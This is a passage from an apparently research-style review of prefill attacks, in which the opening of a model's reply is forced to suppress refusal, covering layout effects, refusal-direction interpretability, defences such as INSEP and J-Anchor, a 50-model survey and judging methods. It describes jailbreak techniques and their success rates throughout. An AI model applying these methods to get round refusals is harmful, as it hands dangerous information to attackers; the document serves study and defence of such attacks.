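Multiple-choice tests also provide evidence that a required form can suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares models' responses to questions about hazardous knowledge with and without answer options. One part of the study uses 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly as multiple choice. With the options listed and no further instruction, the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of the model's refusals, was about 50%. An instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 5%. Merely describing the task as multiple choice left it between 34% and 52%.

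The instruction restricts the form of the reply without asking the model to agree, and that restriction accounts for most of the drop. The researchers then switched off the ten attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, that most favoured the answer letters. The probability of the refusal word rose from below 1% to about 5%, while switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This is direct evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though the recovery was small and did not occur in Qwen3-8B.

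This result is only indirect evidence about headings and lists. Here the user's prompt sets the form, and no one writes the start of the reply. A single letter also leaves no room for a refusal, whereas a numbered item could contain one. The result makes it more plausible that commitment to a form weakens refusals, but it does not measure how strongly a title or a list commits a model.

### Small changes of layout

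Dotsinski and Eustratiadis compared three versions of an opening on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The versions differed in layout, and the title version also left out the words of agreement. Success rates varied between versions by tens of percentage points, and their ranking changed from model to model. Each model answered each request once. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so chance could explain a gap of a few points but is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

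Two of the versions used the same words of agreement and differed only in layout, so agreement cannot explain a difference between them. But layout can signal where an introduction ends. After "Here is a recipe for lentil soup", the sentence might continue with "that my neighbour swears by" or "but check for allergies first". If the layout closes the introduction, the next words should belong to the recipe. This would fit the document explanation, though it does not explain why the order changes from model to model.

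Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that models may reject openings that are too unlike their usual style. Models learn different styles, so the same layout could be typical for one model but unusual for another. The researchers did not test this explanation by varying style while keeping everything else fixed.

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) provides related evidence from attacks that alter the user's message until the model writes a chosen opening itself. It found that a fixed "Sure, here is" was an unnatural start for some models. Replacing it with wording closer to one model's habits made the attack on that model succeed more often. A more natural opening is almost by definition easier to elicit this way. A prefill supplies the opening directly, so its style can matter only through its effect on what the model writes next. The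 result is therefore evidence that style matters when the model has to write the opening, but it doesn't settle whether style matters when the opening is forced.

The opposite effect is also possible, with an unfamiliar opening being more dangerous than a familiar one. If safety training corrects mainly what a model writes, openings that it almost never writes should have received the least correction. Both effects may occur, with different strengths in different models, which would make it hard to predict how openings rank by danger.

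Struppek and colleagues' larger study offers weak evidence about style but does not isolate its effect. Openings with reversed words or stray punctuation generally worked poorly, which fits the style explanation. But these disruptions also tended to lower mathematics scores in two models that otherwise kept their mathematical ability under forced openings, so they may simply make a model worse at continuing any text. Openings adapted to particular reasoning models worked better than general ones, but the adaptation changed their content as well as their style.

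Even an opening that strongly commits a model to a form can fail to prevent a refusal. In Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's tests, all three models sometimes introduced an answer and then refused to give it. One did so especially often, and the resulting text sometimes made little sense.

### The gap in the evidence on numbered lists

The evidence on numbered openings is thinner than the evidence on headings. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis did not test a numbered version. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 types of opening, including some that announce instructions in a sentence, but none that consists only of a heading or "1.". They leave a systematic study of length and structure to future work. It is reasonable to infer from how lists work that a numbered list leads a model to continue from one step to the next, but these studies don't report a separate success rate for numbered openings.

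A useful experiment would test a bare list number separately from a completed first step. The bare number would test whether list form alone weakens refusal. A completed step also supplies part of the answer, so a higher success rate might come mostly from that content rather than the numbering. The same step without its number would serve as a control.

### Why defences need varied openings

A defence can look strong because it is tested with the same opening the model was trained to resist. Suppose that training lowers the rate of harmful replies after "Sure, here is" from 60% to 2%, but leaves the rate after titles at 50%. The measured rate is 2% if the test uses only "Sure, here is", and 26% if it is split equally between the two openings. Someone who tries both openings on every request succeeds at least 50% of the time.

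Zhu and colleagues saw signs of such a gap in models released in 2024, which often began with the standard affirmation and then gave an incomplete or deliberately useless answer. They suggest that developers may have trained on that phrase. When the researchers aimed their attacks at different openings, the success rate on one model rose by more than 50 percentage points. They had selected these openings for their effect, so the increase shows how badly protection can fail to transfer but does not estimate the effect of an average new opening.

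Testing with only the standard affirmation can also understate the risk to a model without special training. In Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's study, counting a request as answered if any of the three versions worked raised the success rate by up to 38 points over the standard affirmation alone. They advise researchers to test defences on a range of openings.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, build this variety into training. They mainly study abliteration, an attack that edits a downloaded model's parameters to remove refusals, but their defence also covers forced openings. They first record the model's own refusals to harmful requests, then train it to produce those refusals even when an opening follows the request. At each training step, they pick a new opening at random from a pool of 86. The openings range from formal to terse and include headings, numbered and bulleted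 steps, bold overviews and the start of code blocks.

The test uses openings that are absent from the training pool, so the model cannot pass by memorising exact strings. In one 7-billion-parameter model, removing this part of the training raised the average harm score under forced openings from 0.022 to 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score averages two forms, a title and an affirmation followed by a line break, so it does not show how well the defence handles each. The test has no numbered openings. Because the training pool already contains headings, the test measures transfer to new wordings more than to a new form. A harder test would leave every numbered opening out of training and then use only those.

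Repeating the same wording in training can have side effects. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines safety training in which the example replies share a fixed opening. Even when that opening was neutral and had no safety-related language, the trained models refused more harmless requests than models trained on replies that gave only reasons. The repeated opening seems to have become a cue to refuse. A defence trained on a single affirmation could likewise learn to react to those exact words, though the study did not test forced openings.

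How replies are scored can also distort comparisons. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 replies by hand and found that automatic judges overstated success by up to 30 percentage points, partly because they counted replies that promised an answer and then stopped as successes. A judge that reads the opening may score an affirmation differently from a bare "1.", even when the model adds nothing useful, because only the affirmation promises an answer. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by hiding the forced opening from their judges.

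A defence should also leave ordinary prefilling usable. Brugere and colleagues train the model to keep giving its original answers to harmless requests, but those examples have no forced openings. They test separately for over-refusal with standard sets of harmless prompts. Starting replies to harmless requests with the same headings and numbered steps would show whether the model's refusals still depend on the request, or whether it has learned to refuse whenever a reply begins that way.

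## What changes inside the model when its opening is forced?

Measurements inside small open-weight models suggest that a model that answers a harmful request after a forced opening has still registered the harm. The forced words leave its interpretation of the request unchanged but weaken the step that would normally turn that interpretation into a refusal.

### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

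As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The activations at the last token of the prompt matter especially because the model calculates the first word of its reply from them.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score. If a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

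Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a pattern in the activations that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

**r** = (mean activations on harmful requests) − (mean activations on harmless requests).

This difference is the refusal direction. When the researchers added it to the activations for harmless requests, models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the direction, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Both effects appeared in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

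The refusal direction is named for its effect. Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request.

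Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including criminal requests and questions with missing information. Two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. A single direction is therefore a reasonable approximation for controlling whether a model refuses, but it leaves out much of how refusal works.

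### Harm recognised but not acted on

Kwon applied these tools to forced openings, mainly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused all 100 harmful requests sent without a prefill, but only 3% when its reply had to begin with "Sure, here is". Few of the replies that did not refuse were evasive. In a separate sample of 50 replies, 48 did not refuse, and manual reading found harmful content in 45 of those 48.

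Kwon also trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. The harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

The forced opening could not have changed these scores. In this kind of model, the activations at a token depend on that token and the ones before it, never on later ones. If the prompt has *m* tokens, the activations at its last token are a function of those tokens alone,

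**h**ₘ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ),

and the forced words *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ first appear at position *m* + 1. The probe therefore receives exactly the same numbers with and without the opening. Kwon accordingly treats the unchanged score as a consequence of the model's design. The experimental finding is that the model had formed a strong reading of harm by the end of the prompt and still answered.

The probe might have learned to detect alarming words instead of harm. To check, Kwon scored harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Their average score was 0.21, and only 12% were above the 0.5 threshold. But unsafe requests from the same test set averaged only 0.49, because the probe was trained on AdvBench, whose requests are phrased differently. Training on a second source of harmful requests raised that average to 0.89 but also put 64% of the harmless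 questions above the threshold. The high scores for answered requests are therefore good evidence for AdvBench-style requests and weaker evidence for harmful requests in general.

The model's reading of harm still had some effect on the reply. After the neutral acknowledgement described earlier, which led to a mix of refusals and answers, the model was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. The AUC for predicting refusal was between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the layer, which is too low to predict refusals reliably. This suggests that a strong opening outweighs the reading of harm but doesn't stop it from affecting the reply.

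A model can also recognize a harmful request without refusing it when its opening isn't forced. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation they spend on each token. In two examples, a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, yet changing a decision about one later layer switched the reply between safe and unsafe. The researchers also copied the layer-16 activations from a harmful request into a harmless one about software security. The model began with something like a refusal, then carried on with the harmless task of explaining how developers can repair vulnerabilities. Later layers evidently have to turn recognition into a refusal, and they can fail to do so.

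### Where in the reply refusal can be restored

Since the harm signal was present in the prompt, Kwon tested whether adding it to the reply would restore refusal. Kwon took the harm direction from the probe and added it at chosen positions across 22 tokens, which covered the forced opening and the first 18 tokens the model wrote itself.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Replies that refused |
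|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| The whole stretch | 41% |
| The first half | 42% |
| The second half, at double strength | 6% |
| The whole stretch, at half strength | 0% |

The first half had as much effect as the whole, and the second half had almost none. Adding the direction only at the start of the reply restored 9%, so the outcome did not depend on a single token. However, the change had to include the forced words. When Kwon changed only the tokens that the model had written, refusals stayed at or below 3%.

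Any large disturbance might disrupt a reply and cause a refusal, so these results need controls. In a related test at fixed settings, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while 24 random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. Their individual results ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one restored more refusals than the harm direction. With a harm direction computed from a separate set of requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm direction therefore has a specific effect, but disturbance alone could account for roughly a third of the refusals it restored.

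A more drastic intervention replaced all the activations at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests. This restored refusal in every case, which would have been the strongest result in the study. But the intervention failed its control, because using the average for harmless requests also restored refusal in every case.

Kwon then tried to transplant a state of refusal. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its normal refusals, subtracted the average for replies with a forced opening, and added the difference to new replies with a forced opening. The difference was calculated from 260 requests and tested on 100 others. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74% when Kwon added it to the first half of the reply, and to 78% when Kwon added it to the whole reply. A random change of the same size restored no refusals. On harmless requests, the transplant raised refusals only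 from 12% to 18%. Results were similar for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with 69% refusals after the transplant and 2% after the random change.

This is Kwon's clearest evidence that a model can still refuse after a forced opening. It is weaker evidence about what the opening removed, because the transplanted activations came from replies that were already refusals and may partly encode the words of those refusals. Kwon attributes the transplant's success to transferring the model's full state instead of a single direction. But the transplant is an average difference, which is itself a single direction, so its advantage may come from where and how Kwon measured that difference.

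### Ordinary continuation or active suppression

A forced opening could prevent refusal passively, by making an answer the most likely continuation, as it would in any language model. It could also trigger a mechanism in a safety-trained model that actively suppresses refusal. In either case, the model would still detect that the request is harmful but answer it anyway.

To separate these explanations, Kwon cut the attention links from the first few tokens the model wrote to the forced opening. Refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. As a control, Kwon cut links of equal total weight to other parts of the prompt, and the figures were 1% and 50%. Cutting the links from later tokens to the opening also had almost no effect. The model was therefore relying on the forced words as it wrote the start of its answer.

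Kwon repeated the experiment on base models, which have no trained refusal to suppress.

| Base model | Harmful content, links intact | Links to the opening cut | Control links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the opening in much the same way, which is strong evidence that most of the effect is ordinary text continuation. Safety training changed what happened when the links were cut. The chat model often refused, while the base model's text got worse.

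The base-model result does not rule out additional suppression in the chat model. Kwon looked for it by tracking where probability went when the cut made the compliant continuation less likely. In the chat model, about 24% of the lost probability moved to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training had therefore added a tendency to refuse, but the measurement cannot show whether the opening was actively suppressing it or refusal was merely the next most likely reply.

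Attention is only one route through the model, so Kwon also tested the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately. Changing only the information about the opening that reached these parts made the compliant continuation less likely, by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, but neither model shifted noticeably towards refusal. Any active suppression would have to work mainly through another route, although this test could have missed a small effect that builds up as the model writes.

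The multiple-choice study described earlier, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. It measured how closely the activations of Llama-3.1-8B matched the refusal direction. The similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but only 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The probability of an answer letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while the usual first word of a refusal remained improbable throughout.

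That competition arises while the model is processing the prompt. A forced opening comes after the prompt, so it cannot affect the same activations. The result makes active suppression more plausible in general, but it does not measure suppression by a prefill.

### How the refusal signal fades

Kwon's main probe measured one position, at the end of the prompt. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked signals of harm and refusal from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, through each forced token and into the text the model then wrote. They studied four open-weight models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and a small version of Gemma 4.

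Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes more likely, at that position or later. The refusal signal measures how far the activations favour words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". To put both on a common scale, the researchers compared each reading *c* with readings from harmless conversations, which had mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

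*z* = (*c* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A score of 0 is the average for harmless text, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above it.

The harm and refusal signals both weakened as the forced opening went on, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the opening, it had fallen to the level of harmless text, while the harm signal stayed above that level and was still detectable as the model wrote its answer. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply when an attack failed than when it succeeded. Yang, Zhao and Li call this pattern "refusal-state erosion".

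Yang, Zhao and Li's finding that the harm signal fades is compatible with Kwon's finding that it is unchanged, because the two studies measured different positions. Kwon measured activations at the end of the prompt, which are fixed before the opening begins. Yang, Zhao and Li measured the forced tokens, for which the model computes new activations that can carry forward less and less of the earlier signal. Kwon's interventions also had to include these tokens to restore refusal.

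Measurements taken at forced words are harder to interpret than those taken at the end of the prompt. Kwon also measured the harm signal at the start of the reply, where it fell from 2.80 without a prefill to 0.22 with the usual affirmation. But the harmless opening "Here's a fun fact:" lowered it further, to −0.82. Kwon concluded that the measurement partly reflected the words at that position, and did not use it as evidence of how refusal fails.

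The same problem could affect the fading curves. Their baseline comes from ordinary replies to harmless requests, which contain different words from the forced openings. The refusal signal also measures a tendency towards words like "sorry", and these should become less likely in the middle of any compliant sentence. Some of the longer openings in the study came from harmful answers, so their wording could have kept the harm signal high. A test could force the same opening after harmless and harmful requests and compare the signals token by token, which would show how much of each signal comes from the request.

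Yang, Zhao and Li used their observation to build a defence, J-Anchor, which strengthens the refusal signal as it fades. Its results give some evidence that losing this signal causes the harmful replies. On one set of requests with a short opening, J-Anchor cut the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 65.2% to 1.0%, while the same procedure with random directions cut it only to 49.5%. In Gemma 4, however, random directions lowered the rate from 82.7% to 0.3%, about as well as the refusal signal did, so the defence's success in that model cannot show that losing the signal caused the harmful replies.

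A similar drop can occur when a model chooses its own opening. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. While processing harmful requests, the two models in each pair had fairly close refusal signals. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model, which usually began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright".

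The fall in the signal could again partly reflect the word itself, but here the researchers also tested the effect of changing that word. Replacing the first token with a single safety-related one lowered the rate of harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in another. The opening therefore affected the outcome but did not fully determine it, since many replies that began with "Okay" still ended in refusal.

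*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a probe on the first token of a model's reasoning could predict well whether the model would refuse in its final answer. This is compatible with a sharp drop at that token, because a signal can fall on average and still be higher for requests the model will refuse.

### Jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt

A jailbreak that changes the user's message can alter the activations at the end of the prompt, but a forced opening cannot. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at a template marker just after it, both of which come before the reply begins.

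| Form of jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A role for the model to play | Present | Suppressed |
| A reworded request | Suppressed | Present |
| A request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| A forced opening | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first three rows are measurements by Chua and colleagues. The last follows from the order in which a model processes text. The reworded requests are hard to explain with any simple account of refusal, because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was present before the reply.

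Arditi and colleagues earlier studied a jailbreak that adds a disruptive string to the end of a request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string reduced the refusal signal at the end of the prompt to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal signal shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added string. The researchers tested only one string in one model, but the result shows that a jailbreak can weaken refusal before the reply starts.

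The signals partly returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues found strong signals of both harm and refusal during replies to the role-play and reworded requests, and weaker ones during replies to requests disguised as code. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its reply. They measured each signal at the token where it peaked for that form of jailbreak, so it may not have stayed high throughout the reply. This may explain why they found a strong refusal signal during harmful replies, while the one that Yang, Zhao and Li tracked had faded by the end of the opening.

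A jailbreak that forces the response's opening doesn't affect a monitor that reads the activations at the end of the prompt, but one that rewrites the prompt can cause errors in the monitor's output.

### Evidence from larger models

Kwon, whose study of forced openings is the most detailed, ran the full set of interventions only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. The parts repeated on larger models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B resisted the same opening better, still refusing 24% of harmful requests, compared with 98% without a prefill. Cutting its attention links to the opening eliminated harmful instructions from its replies, while the control cut left them in 23%. But cutting those links did not increase refusals, which were at 20% afterwards. The harmful answers still depended on the forced words, as in the smaller model, but they were replaced by something other than recognisable refusals.

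Kwon also failed to find a single component responsible for refusal. Switching off each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn never lowered the refusal rate. A probe using all the activations predicted with an AUC of about 0.85 whether the model would refuse after a weak opening, while the best single direction reached 0.73. The information that predicts refusal seems to be spread across many directions in the Qwen models, but in SmolLM2-1.7B a single direction did as well as the full probe.

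The largest model Kwon tested was Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and extensive safety training. A forced opening reduced its refusals from 100% to 15%, and the requests it answered still had an average harm score of 0.96. Switching off attention one layer at a time lowered refusals substantially only at the first layer, where it also made the text less coherent. Kwon did not repeat the transplant or the attention cut on this model, so these results support the finding that models can detect harm without refusing, but not the explanation for it.

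## How exposed are current models?

In the largest survey so far, almost every open-weight model gave harmful answers to most plainly harmful requests once researchers forced the start of its reply and tried enough openings. Closed models are harder to assess because outsiders usually cannot prefill their replies, so most evidence comes from their developers and government testers. For both kinds of model, the reported rates depend heavily on how researchers count successful attacks.

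### A survey of 50 open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published results for 50 open-weight models from six providers. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 and 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers tried 115 forced openings on each of the 179 plainly harmful requests described earlier, which gave 20,585 replies per model. They counted a reply as a success only if two judge models classified it as harmful and one of them rated its helpfulness 4 or 5 out of 5.

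The researchers looked most closely at six large, recent models. With five tries per request, the most successful type of opening drew harmful replies to more than 90% of requests in four of the models and 74% in a fifth. The rates for these five approached 100% when a success with any of the 115 openings counted. The sixth model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, had lower rates, at about 32% with the most successful type and 75% with all of the openings.

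As a baseline, the researchers made the same number of tries without a forced opening. Most of the Llama models, and the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, still gave at least one harmful reply to a large share of requests. Repetition therefore explains much of their high rates with forced openings. The effect of the opening itself is clearer in Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the models that refused most reliably without a prefill, yet five tries with the most effective type of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests. How reliably a model refuses plain harmful requests therefore seems to be a poor guide to what it will do once someone else has begun its reply.

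Larger models were generally no safer. Within most families, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was similar at every size, and in one family of Qwen reasoning models it rose with size. But this measure can hide differences in how often each try succeeds. A model that gives a harmful reply on 20% of tries and one that does so on 5% both have a more than 99% chance of giving at least one in 115 independent tries. The result therefore shows that size doesn't protect a model against a persistent attacker, but leaves open whether it makes each try less likely to work.

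Most of the requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so the survey does not show how well forced openings work on specialised technical questions. Developers have also released newer open-weight models since February, and the J-Anchor results for a small version of Gemma 4 show that at least one newer family has the same weakness.

### What reasoning before the answer changes

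In reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues mainly forced the start of the reasoning rather than the answer. When this worked on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, the Qwen3 models or Z.ai's GLM-4.7, the harmful material usually appeared in the reasoning, and the model often went on to refuse in its final answer.

The researchers counted these replies as successes because the material in the reasoning was detailed and well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can read its reasoning, so a later refusal doesn't keep the material from them. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal. The survey's rates for reasoning models therefore apply to people who run the models themselves, and are probably too high for such a service.

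Reasoning can also help a model resist. The two versions of Qwen3-Next allow a fairly close comparison because only one reasons before answering. The most effective single type of opening succeeded on about 32% of requests for the reasoning version and more than 90% for the other. The two versions were also trained differently, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone.

In another of the large models, training had made the reasoning fairly robust but had left the answer dependent on it. When the researchers forced the start of the model's reasoning, at least one opening drew a harmful reply for only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When it answered without reasoning first, the rate was at least 99%. This agrees with the *ShallowDefend* result described earlier, in which training changed a model most near the point where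 it decided how to respond.

No reasoning model in the survey was fully robust. The 32% rate for Qwen3-Next's reasoning version comes from openings that the researchers wrote for any model. Openings adapted to that model raised the rate to about 55%, though the researchers spent little effort refining them. A low rate against general openings can therefore mean that a model is robust, or only that nobody has yet studied how it reasons.

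### What counts as a harmful reply

The simplest judge is a program that searches a reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It counts a refusal if it finds one and a successful attack if it doesn't. A content judge is a model or a person who reads the reply and decides whether it gives the harmful information. Suppose a developer tells a model to keep a lentil soup recipe secret, and somebody forces its reply to begin with "Sure, here is". If the rest of the reply contains neither the recipe nor a listed phrase, the phrase search would count a successful attack and the content judge would not.

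| Rest of the reply | Word-matching judge | Judge of content |
|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | Leak | Leak |
| The full recipe, then "I'm sorry, I can't share that" | Safe | Leak |
| A poem about lentils | Leak | Safe |
| "Put everything in a pot and heat it" | Leak | Depends on how much detail the judge requires |

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, applied both kinds of judge to 79 models. Their attacks were all in the user's message, with no forced openings. The word-matching judge counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least 10 characters and none of 30 refusal phrases, while GPT-4o-mini judged the content. The models' attack success rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.86, so models with higher rates under one judge usually had higher rates under the other. The rates themselves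 could still differ, since the correlation would be perfect even if one judge always reported twice the other's rate. Word-matching may therefore be good enough for ranking models by their vulnerability to ordinary jailbreaks, but not for estimating how often they give harmful information.

Forced openings make word-matching less reliable because they fill the place where refusal phrases normally appear. In Kwon's experiment with the promised poem, a word-matching judge would have reported a success rate near 100%, although none of the replies contained harmful instructions. The same judge would wrongly record a refusal when a reasoning model gives harmful details in its reasoning and then apologises.

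Struppek and colleagues counted a reply as a failed attack if it gave some real help but rated only 3 out of 5, even though the model had not refused. Their success rates are therefore conservative estimates of how often an opening gets past a refusal. The rates could still overstate the danger, because neither judge checked whether the information was correct. The researchers expect that most of it was, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

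Their own tests on harmless questions give some reason for doubt. When they made one model answer without reasoning, nearly every type of opening reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, by 10 to 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2%. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by an average of 14.8 points. The harmful requests are mostly for facts, so the loss on the science questions is probably the better guide. Most openings made little difference to the mathematics scores of the two Qwen3-Next models, which could still reason.

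The researchers also compared forced openings with abliteration, which edits a model's parameters. With five tries per request and no forced opening, abliterated versions of gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3-Next models gave harmful replies to between 78% and 98% of requests. The lowest rate, 78%, was for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The most effective type of forced opening reached 32% on that model with the same number of tries.

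GPT-5.2 then compared harmful replies from abliterated models with those produced by a forced opening, judging clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the abliterated model's reply in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models, but for gpt-oss-120b it chose the reply with a forced opening in 87% of cases. Two models can therefore have similar success rates even if one gives much fuller answers.

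### One try or many

The earlier calculation, in which a 5% chance of success per try rises to nearly 100% after 115 tries, uses the same chance for every request. Real requests differ, so the effect of repetition depends on how the successes are spread across them. If 5% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, 5% of all tries succeed, but the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 5% after 115 tries each.

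Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a good example, though it concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on Mythos 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45% of the attempts succeeded. If the chance had been the same everywhere, the expected share of scenarios with at least one success would have been

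1 − (1 − 0.0045)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or about 24 of the 40. The attacker in fact succeeded in 8. The model's weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios, and further attempts elsewhere gained little.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. With additional safeguards switched on, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance could explain the change, but a developer could report the same test as either an improvement or a setback.

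Qwen3-Next's reasoning version shows a mixture of these patterns for forced openings. Trying other types of opening raised the share of requests that succeeded from 32% to 75%, so different openings worked on different requests. But the remaining quarter failed with all 115 openings.

The relevant measure depends on who controls the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like, so the success rate after many tries matters. When the model runs on a company's servers, repeated attempts increase the chance that somebody notices, as Anthropic points out for prompt injection.

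### Noticing inserted words and resisting them

The calculations earlier in the report were based on the assumption that a model continues a pasted opening as it would continue its own words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish their own earlier output from text that somebody has inserted or edited, an ability the researchers call "prefill awareness". Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

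Noticing and resisting were measured separately. A model counted as noticing if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of the text in its turn was not its own. It counted as resisting if it moved away from the inserted text's direction and back towards its usual answer, whether or not it mentioned the insertion.

A model might break off from harmful text simply because it objects to the content, so the researchers used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as "Mountains or beaches?" For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way under seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice at the start of the model's reply. A model that always chose mountains, for example, resisted if its reply opened with praise of beaches but still ended by choosing mountains.

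The researchers tested eight models this way, inserting text in the reasoning, at the start of the answer or as a complete earlier reply. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position. It never classified its own text as inserted. The table shows its results for insertions in the reasoning, which the researchers had to imitate inside the visible reply.

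| | Resisted | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 24% | 11% |
| Did not notice | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 resisted insertions more often when it noticed them, about two-thirds of the time compared with about two-fifths when it did not. With insertions at the start of the answer, which are closest to an ordinary prefill, it noticed but went along in 28% of cases and resisted without noticing in 12%. Across all the models and types of insertion, however, noticing and resisting were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

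One reason is that noticing inserted reasoning and resisting it depend on different cues. When the researchers had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models noticed it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer because it strongly tends to give that answer, with no sign that it has recognised the inserted words as foreign.

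The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In the main test, the model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. Under the most favourable conditions, Opus 4.5 noticed 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Models warned in advance noticed and resisted more insertions, but also disowned more of their own text. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they did so rarely, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it has not noticed.

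A model's denial that it wrote a text doesn't always show that it can recognize its own writing. On long transcripts of coding work, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and removing them changed the results substantially.

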